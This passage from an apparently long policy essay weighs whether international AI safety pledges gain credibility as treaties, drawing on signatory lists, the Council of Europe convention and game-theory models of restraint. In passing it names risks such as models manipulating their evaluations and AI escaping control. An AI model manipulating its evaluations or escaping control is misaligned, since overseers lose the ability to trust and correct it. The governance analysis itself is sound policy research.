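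Researchers could check all three in a year's time, although none has a deadline. Elsewhere the wording is much looser. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models to some degree could sign this and change nothing. On incident reports, which matter most for the 48-hour promise, the signatories said they were committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but not which incidents anyone must report or how soon. They only recognized the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

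Sources even disagree about who signed. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The lists probably differ only because some signatures arrived late. But an outsider who wants to hold a signatory to its word needs to know that it signed, and a treaty has a depositary, an office that keeps the official record of who has joined.

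Whichever list is used, only five of the twenty countries behind the September call signed in Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The others may not have been invited. China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States, although Bessent took part in the meeting.

### A treaty that asks for little

States have also written a binding agreement on AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

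The convention could not enter into force until five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, had ratified it, and none did in its first year. Within a year of the Seoul summit, by contrast, most of the companies there had published their safety frameworks. After a year, the partners of a state that signed the convention had gained very little legal protection. It would still be unfair to call the delay a broken promise, because a state that signs a treaty only says that it will consider ratifying it.

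They would not gain much from ratification either, because the convention leaves states a lot of discretion. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because of the word "maintain", a government can comply by keeping the laws it already has. The rules apply in full to public authorities, but for private companies a government can either apply the same rules or address the risks by "other appropriate measures".

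The convention excludes national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Most research on unreleased systems is also exempt. A party must assess whether the most dangerous uses of AI call for a ban or a moratorium, but it need not impose one. The parties must report on what they have done and will meet to discuss it, but the convention gives no court the power to rule on a breach.

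The hidden accident in the 48-hour example would probably fall outside the convention, particularly if it happened in a laboratory or a military project. The convention is therefore a treaty that doesn't require much change in behavior. The Seoul commitments were not a treaty, but they required some change, set a date, and have led to more visible action. This is a single pair of cases, and one of them concerns companies, but it is what Guzman and Meyer would expect when negotiators accept weaker terms to get a binding text.

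### What a refusal to sign reveals

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, India and France, signed a statement supporting open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

Two governments' refusal to sign is evidence against the view that such texts are pure cheap talk. If signing had no consequences, they should have signed and enjoyed the goodwill, so they must have expected some harm from it. They may have feared that campaigners and other governments would later quote the text at them, as dissidents quoted the Helsinki Final Act. In that case, breaking a soft pledge does harm the government that made it, even if only slightly.

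Fear of being held to a text explains the refusals to sign in Paris less well than it seems to. Governments with that fear should sign vague texts and avoid demanding ones, but the Paris statement was among the vaguest, and it is hard to think of anything the United States could have done that would clearly have broken it. The same American administration later agreed to something more concrete, a communication channel with China. Both the American and British governments had also signed the Council of Europe's binding convention only five months before Paris.

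A change of president explains the US pattern better than anything in the texts. Biden's government signed the Bletchley Declaration and the convention. Trump had been back in office for three weeks when Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Since then the United States has joined neither of the autumn 2026 calls and, as Stan reports, has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. Kratsios said the government rejected any "globalist scheme of control". These statements seem to be aimed at American voters and companies at least as much as they reflect a cautious reading of treaty law.

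Britain had also changed government since Bletchley, but the Labour government that refused to sign in Paris was the same one that had signed the convention. A government spokesman said the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security, so the British complaint was that the text was too weak. If the Dutch list is right, the United Kingdom then signed the Paris Call of 2026, which covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. That is consistent with the reason it gave for refusing in Paris. It is also consistent with a less flattering explanation, which the government denied, that in early 2025 it did not want to begin its relationship with the new American administration by signing something the United States had rejected.

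China stayed out of the 2024 Seoul blueprint on military AI, then agreed with Biden on one of its main points. In February 2026, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration, supported by 35 countries, that affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons. Nine months later, according to Bessent, their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Both governments seem more willing to agree to this principle with their main rival than with a large group of states. One sensible reason is that a bilateral deal gets each of them something from the only other country whose military AI it really fears.

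The two explanations for refusals also overlap. Refusing to sign can please voters at home only if some of them think a signature would have meant something. They may be wrong, or they may simply dislike seeing their president sign alongside foreign governments, whatever the text says. But if enough people treat a declaration as a commitment, a leader who signs it and then ignores it will have to explain why.

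Partner states should be careful about reading much into a government's absence from a list of endorsers. The leaders behind the Call for Control left it open for others to endorse, and a government that has not endorsed it may be undecided or may never have been asked. China has given no public reason for most of its absences. A public refusal with reasons, such as Britain's in 2025, is more informative because partners can hold the government to those reasons when a stronger text is proposed.

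Refusing to sign also seems to bring little penalty. Critics in Britain said the government had damaged its reputation as a leader in AI safety, yet 21 months later it was apparently welcome to sign the next declaration in the same city. Bessent joined that meeting too, representing a government that had rejected the previous statement and would not sign the new one.

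## What AI commitments lose without treaty form, and what could replace it

The credibility a government gives up by leaving an AI promise out of a treaty depends on what it could gain by cheating. In the earlier example, breaking a pledge harmed a government by 2 units and breaking a treaty by 8, so a treaty changed its behavior only if it stood to gain between 2 and 8 by cheating. A government would gain almost nothing by breaking some AI promises and a moderate amount by breaking others. For a few, the gain might be more than any treaty could take away.

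### Promises that hardly anyone would want to break

If American and Chinese officials agree on a format for incident alerts, or on a standard test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a declaration works nearly as well as a treaty because neither side gains by secretly using a different format or test. The same is true of warnings that the sender badly wants the other side to receive.

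Governments sometimes adopt similar rules without even a declaration. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes this convergence in rules on reporting AI incidents. California makes companies report critical incidents, New York sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and China requires rapid reporting of serious incidents. But these rules are domestic. A promise to tell a rival government about an incident is a separate commitment, and one that a government would be more tempted to break.

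### Promises with a moderate temptation

A government would gain something by hiding an embarrassing accident in a company's own data centre, but probably not enough to justify losing its partner's cooperation for good. It might be similarly tempted to suppress a bad test result, or to let a national company skip a promised outside evaluation and get its product to market first. The added consequences of breaking a treaty could decide whether the government keeps promises like these, so it probably gives up the most credibility on them when it signs a declaration instead.

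How much credibility a treaty would add is uncertain, because nobody has measured how much more a state loses by breaking a treaty than by breaking a non-binding commitment. Wallace's survey suggests that American voters would hardly notice the difference. Negotiators could also lose the treaty's advantage by accepting weaker terms to get a binding text, a danger the Council of Europe's AI convention illustrates. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that eight of the jurisdictions it covers negotiated or signed the convention, but that doing so gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose AI, the broadly capable models behind today's chatbots and agents.

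Several lawyers want governments to be more ambitious. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. (Harold Koh was the State Department's legal adviser under Obama.) Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can limit this development in ways that others can verify and audit.

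If each government prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead alone, the two would be in something like the stag hunt described earlier. Law can then overcome their distrust by making a breach even slightly more damaging to the government that commits it.

Others think the incentives are much worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If both states have a capability of 10 and the multiple is 1, each has a security of 0. A state's security falls to −5 if it pauses while its rival reaches 15, so both keep racing and do as little as they can about safety. The formula leaves out the harm from an AI that escapes control, on the grounds that a rival's lead is the more immediate danger. Governments that feared the technology itself more would be less tempted to race.

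### Giving up a decisive lead

The temptation would be greatest if advanced AI could give one state a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the power to prevail over every rival indefinitely. States could promise not to build such systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until AI development could proceed safely. Alternatively, a state could build them and promise not to use them to destroy anyone else's independence.

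*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks whether the United States could make that kind of promise believable. It calls an attack on another country's survival *trampling*, and a policy of not trampling anyone, even when it would be easy, *restraint*. The United States would adopt the policy out of self-interest, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to be trampled might attack first, while it still could.

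Patell and Guest consider penalties for going back on a public promise. The penalty for breaching a treaty is one of these, so their argument shows the obstacles a treaty would face, although they do not compare treaties with declarations.

They divide costly signals into four kinds, following Kai Quek. Fearon described two of them, tying hands and sunk costs. An *instalment cost* is one the state must pay later, whether or not it keeps its promise. When a country builds a military base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. A state pays a *reducible cost* at the start and recovers some or all of it by keeping its promise, as it would with a refundable deposit.

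This simplified version of their model uses invented numbers. Peace is worth 0 to the United States and a preventive war is worth -20. An aggressive American government would gain 100 from dominating its rivals, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The table shows what the aggressive government gets after sending a signal of size 15.

| Signal | When the government pays 15 | If it keeps its promise | If it breaks its promise |
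|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | 0 | 100 − 15 = 85 |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever it does | −15 | 100 − 15 = 85 |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | −15 | 100 − 15 = 85 |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but it recovers the 15 if it keeps the promise | 0 | 100 − 15 = 85 |

The aggressive government breaks its promise in every case. A larger signal would change its decision only if the loss depended on whether it kept the promise. With a penalty or a deposit of 110, breaking the promise would leave it with −10, so it would prefer peace. With a sunk or instalment cost of any size, breaking the promise leaves it 100 better off than keeping it.

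A treaty ties hands, so it belongs to the more promising group. But if the penalty is 2 for breaking a pledge and 8 for breaking a treaty, the aggressive government gets 98 in the first case and 92 in the second, a difference hardly worth negotiating over.

### Why an aggressive state would pay what a restrained one would

In Lisa Martin's model of entry costs, a sunk cost is informative because a reliable government would pay more than an opportunist. Patell and Guest find instead that an aggressive government would pay more than a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20, which is what it would save by avoiding a preventive war. The aggressive government would pay up to 120, because it would also gain 100 by trampling its rivals. It would therefore accept any cost that the restrained government would, so a rival that sees the cost paid learns nothing about which kind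 of government it faces.

This result depends on war being equally bad for both kinds of government. If a restrained government expected to lose 130 from a war, while an aggressive one still expected to lose 20, a payment of 125 would distinguish them. But the difference between their losses would have to exceed the value of dominance, and it's hard to see how a rival could be confident that it did.

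Tying hands can also separate the two kinds of government, but only in the strange case where the aggressive government is so worried about leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight a preventive war. The penalty must also be at least 120, enough to cancel both the value of dominance and the benefit of avoiding war.

### When power or intentions shift

Even a penalty of 110 might shrink over time, which Patell and Guest call the *power-shift problem*. States punish one another through later dealings, such as trade, alliances and votes, and a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need them. If AI made it vastly richer, a penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial by the time it was imposed. The legal remedies for breach of a treaty have the same weakness, because claiming reparation or suspending an agreement hurts only a state that still depends on others.

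Punishment at home might not replace them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Even for ordinary promises, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* that studies often find audience costs but provide thinner evidence that these are large enough to bind a leader. A government might still keep its promise because it would rather lead a prosperous world than rule a hostile one, but Patell and Guest think this motive is probably not enough.

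The *type-shift problem* is that the government making the promise may not be the one that ends up with the power. Voters may replace it, or its members may change their minds as they get close to dominance. In the model, a rival compares its loss from a preventive war with its expected loss from holding back, which is the loss from being trampled times the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled, it holds back only while it puts that chance at 20% or less. If it would lose 1,000 from being trampled, the limit is 2%.

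This calculation seems too pessimistic about penalties. It assumes that a government that turns aggressive will dominate its rivals, which is reasonable if only its good intentions were holding it back. But a penalty larger than the value of dominance would deter the new government too, unless it valued dominance more highly than its predecessor did. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, but a treaty has the advantage of binding those officials' successors. It would still be difficult to make the penalty large enough.

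### What changes when rivals are uncertain

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be very difficult if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which a rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it to dominate others.

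Suppose a rival puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 70%. Its chance of being trampled is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, just above the 20% at which it would attack. A signal that lowered the 70% to 60% would reduce the overall chance to 18% and prevent the war. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the signal would have to lower the 70% to 20%.

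A weak signal can matter a great deal, and a treaty might be one. But a declaration might also be enough. The choice between them would matter only if a rival was close to attacking and the treaty was slightly more convincing.

The promise might not have to last long either, because rivals may expect to catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead stayed that short, a treaty's notice period could cover most of the dangerous time, even though notice achieved little when the United States left the INF Treaty. The notice period would not help if the government ignored it or if a small lead quickly grew into a large one.

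The argument that a treaty would be futile depends largely on a decisive advantage being possible, which Patell and Guest say is not at all clear. To gain one, a state would have to reduce the damage from retaliation to a level it could accept, presumably by finding or stopping almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons. A state that could not do this might still need allies, customers and a rival that did not feel cornered, even if its AI were far better than anyone else's. Breaking a treaty would then still hurt it, so treaty form would matter for some military promises.

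However, rivals could start a war over an advantage that does not exist. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A promise of restraint could make rivals more afraid. If the Pentagon announced strict rules for AI-designed weapons, they might conclude that it would soon have such weapons.

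### Agreeing to brake early

Governments could also try to keep the temptation from growing so large. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact for states that don't trust each other. Washington and Beijing would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their evaluations, or an unusual jump in computing power. If these signs showed that dangerous abilities were approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, each side would slow or pause specified work before the abilities arrived. The two governments would not have to agree on values, privacy, military uses or a permanent speed limit for AI.

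Acting early matters for credibility as well as safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that choose whether to pause or advance between public reviews. Each does best by advancing while the other pauses, and if one breaks out late, the other has no chance to punish it. A government that ignores an early warning sign gains much less, and its partner can still respond by resuming its own work. The promise to pause is then more like an ordinary one, with a moderate temptation to break it, and a treaty could help enforce such a promise.

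Wagman aims to make cheating detectable and penalized heavily enough that complying is the better choice. This does not strictly require a treaty, though Wagman (2026) had earlier urged governments to translate shared risk into binding commitment. Wagman chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets non-binding standards against money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks treat those countries more warily. This is a real penalty for breaking soft law, but it hurts most in countries that depend heavily on foreign banks. The United States and China would be much harder to pressure this way.

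An early limit on AI development would also preserve one country's lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Such threats might supply the penalty that the law lacks. But a government that signs under pressure reveals little about its intentions, and it may leave once the pressure lifts.

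Punishment also depends on a partner willing to carry it out. *The Closing Window* (2026) acknowledges that leaders may be unwilling to commit to this, but predicts that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI will be worried enough to enforce the agreement. That is plausible for the leaders who sign, but their successors may be less worried, so the type-shift problem also applies to the partner's willingness to punish.

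### Deposits, chips and expensive signals

Without a treaty, a state could still try to make breaking a promise more damaging to itself, provided that its partner could tell whether it had kept the promise. The most direct method would be to place assets in escrow, with a third party that returns them only if the state complies. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This arrangement also solves a problem with money, which is that the state would want it back on some date and could wait until then to attack.

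But nobody knows how large the deposit should be, and one large enough to deter an aggressive government might be politically impossible. A state with overwhelming power might also take its assets back by force, although it would have to surprise the host and its victim at the same time. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept this arrangement today. A deposit might work better when the temptation to break a pledge is moderate, because a modest deposit could make a state lose as much by breaking the pledge as it would by breaking a treaty. But states almost never agree to pay each other damages, and a deposit is much like paying them in advance. The host would also need clear rules on when it could keep the chips, and the owner would probably want those rules in a binding agreement.

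Chips could instead enforce the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that would not train a model above a certain size unless it passed safety checks. A state that made its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones, but only gradually. Like a treaty's notice period, the delay would give other states time to react, and a government could not avoid it by ignoring the law. The technology might take several years to develop, according to one estimate that Patell and Guest cite.

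Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner proposed more conventional signals in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They use the same four categories as Patell and Guest:

- tying hands, for example by publicly committing to test AI models
- sunk costs, such as licensing rules or large investments in testing facilities
- instalment costs, such as continuing verification and systems for keeping track of AI chips
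- reducible costs, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret

Most of these would be useful for ordinary promises. But for a promise to give up a decisive lead, Patell and Guest's argument implies that an aggressive state would willingly pay for the testing facilities too. The value of verification also depends little on its cost, because a partner that can check another country's chips would learn just as much if checking were cheap.

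The report acknowledges limits to its proposals. Companies lead much of AI development, and their incentives may differ from their government's, so a foreign observer may not know whose intentions a signal reveals. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that transparency can conflict with security, because proving that a model is safe may require a developer to reveal something that helps a rival build one.

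### Published conduct and domestic law

A state or company can also publish rules for its own conduct and let outsiders check whether it follows them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues for this approach from a Chinese perspective, preferring mechanisms that make deception harder and its consequences worse to unproven goodwill. Dong wants scientists from several countries to work out how to run independent checks while protecting trade secrets and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

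Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. This would send a signal even if officials could bypass the specification, but it would be far from a guarantee. Training does not reliably make a model follow its specification, and anyone who holds the weights can easily undo some of that training. Before relying on this signal, a rival state would also have to rule out secret models that follow other rules.

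Published rules are easy to change, too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI companies revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, and when one weakens its standards, its competitors have a reason to follow. An audit can show that a company broke its rules but can't stop it from loosening them. Publishing rules therefore replaces a treaty's clarity better than it replaces a treaty's limits on withdrawal.

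Domestic law makes the rules harder to change. A court can enforce them against a company, and sometimes against the government itself, which is more than most treaties offer. Simmons found that countries with a strong rule of law kept their IMF promise more often, which suggests that foreigners have some reason to rely on courts in such countries. They have less reason where judges rarely rule against the government.

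Patell and Guest propose that Congress require presidents to consult it before a first strike, so that a president who broke a promise of restraint would also be defying Congress. Such a requirement would need to be worded as carefully as a treaty. A 2014 war powers bill, for example, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An attack by AI weapons might involve no service members and take less than a week. Existing law on covert action also lets a president limit what most members of Congress are told, potentially indefinitely. None of the three reform bills that Patell and Guest cite became law.

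Law may be more useful for accident reports, because it can take the decision away from the people an accident embarrasses. Sawada and colleagues show that a state can benefit from committing in advance, through a law or an automated system, to a rule for how it will visibly act on what it later learns. They wrote about threats, where the state does not yet know how determined it will be in a crisis, but the idea applies fairly well to the 48-hour promise. A statute could require companies to report serious accidents to a regulator, and the regulator to forward every report that met written criteria to the foreign partner. To hide an accident, the government would then have to break its own law instead of just failing to make a call.

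AI agents might eventually carry out such instructions themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that they could serve as commitment devices that act on complex conditions, but warns that the ability to make credible commitments can also create new risks. An agent could presumably carry out a threat as reliably as it sends a warning.

A reporting statute would achieve most of what the treaty version of the 48-hour promise was meant to achieve, and American courts, at least, could enforce it. But the foreign partner would have no legal claim if the government ignored the statute, and the legislature could repeal it without notifying the partner.
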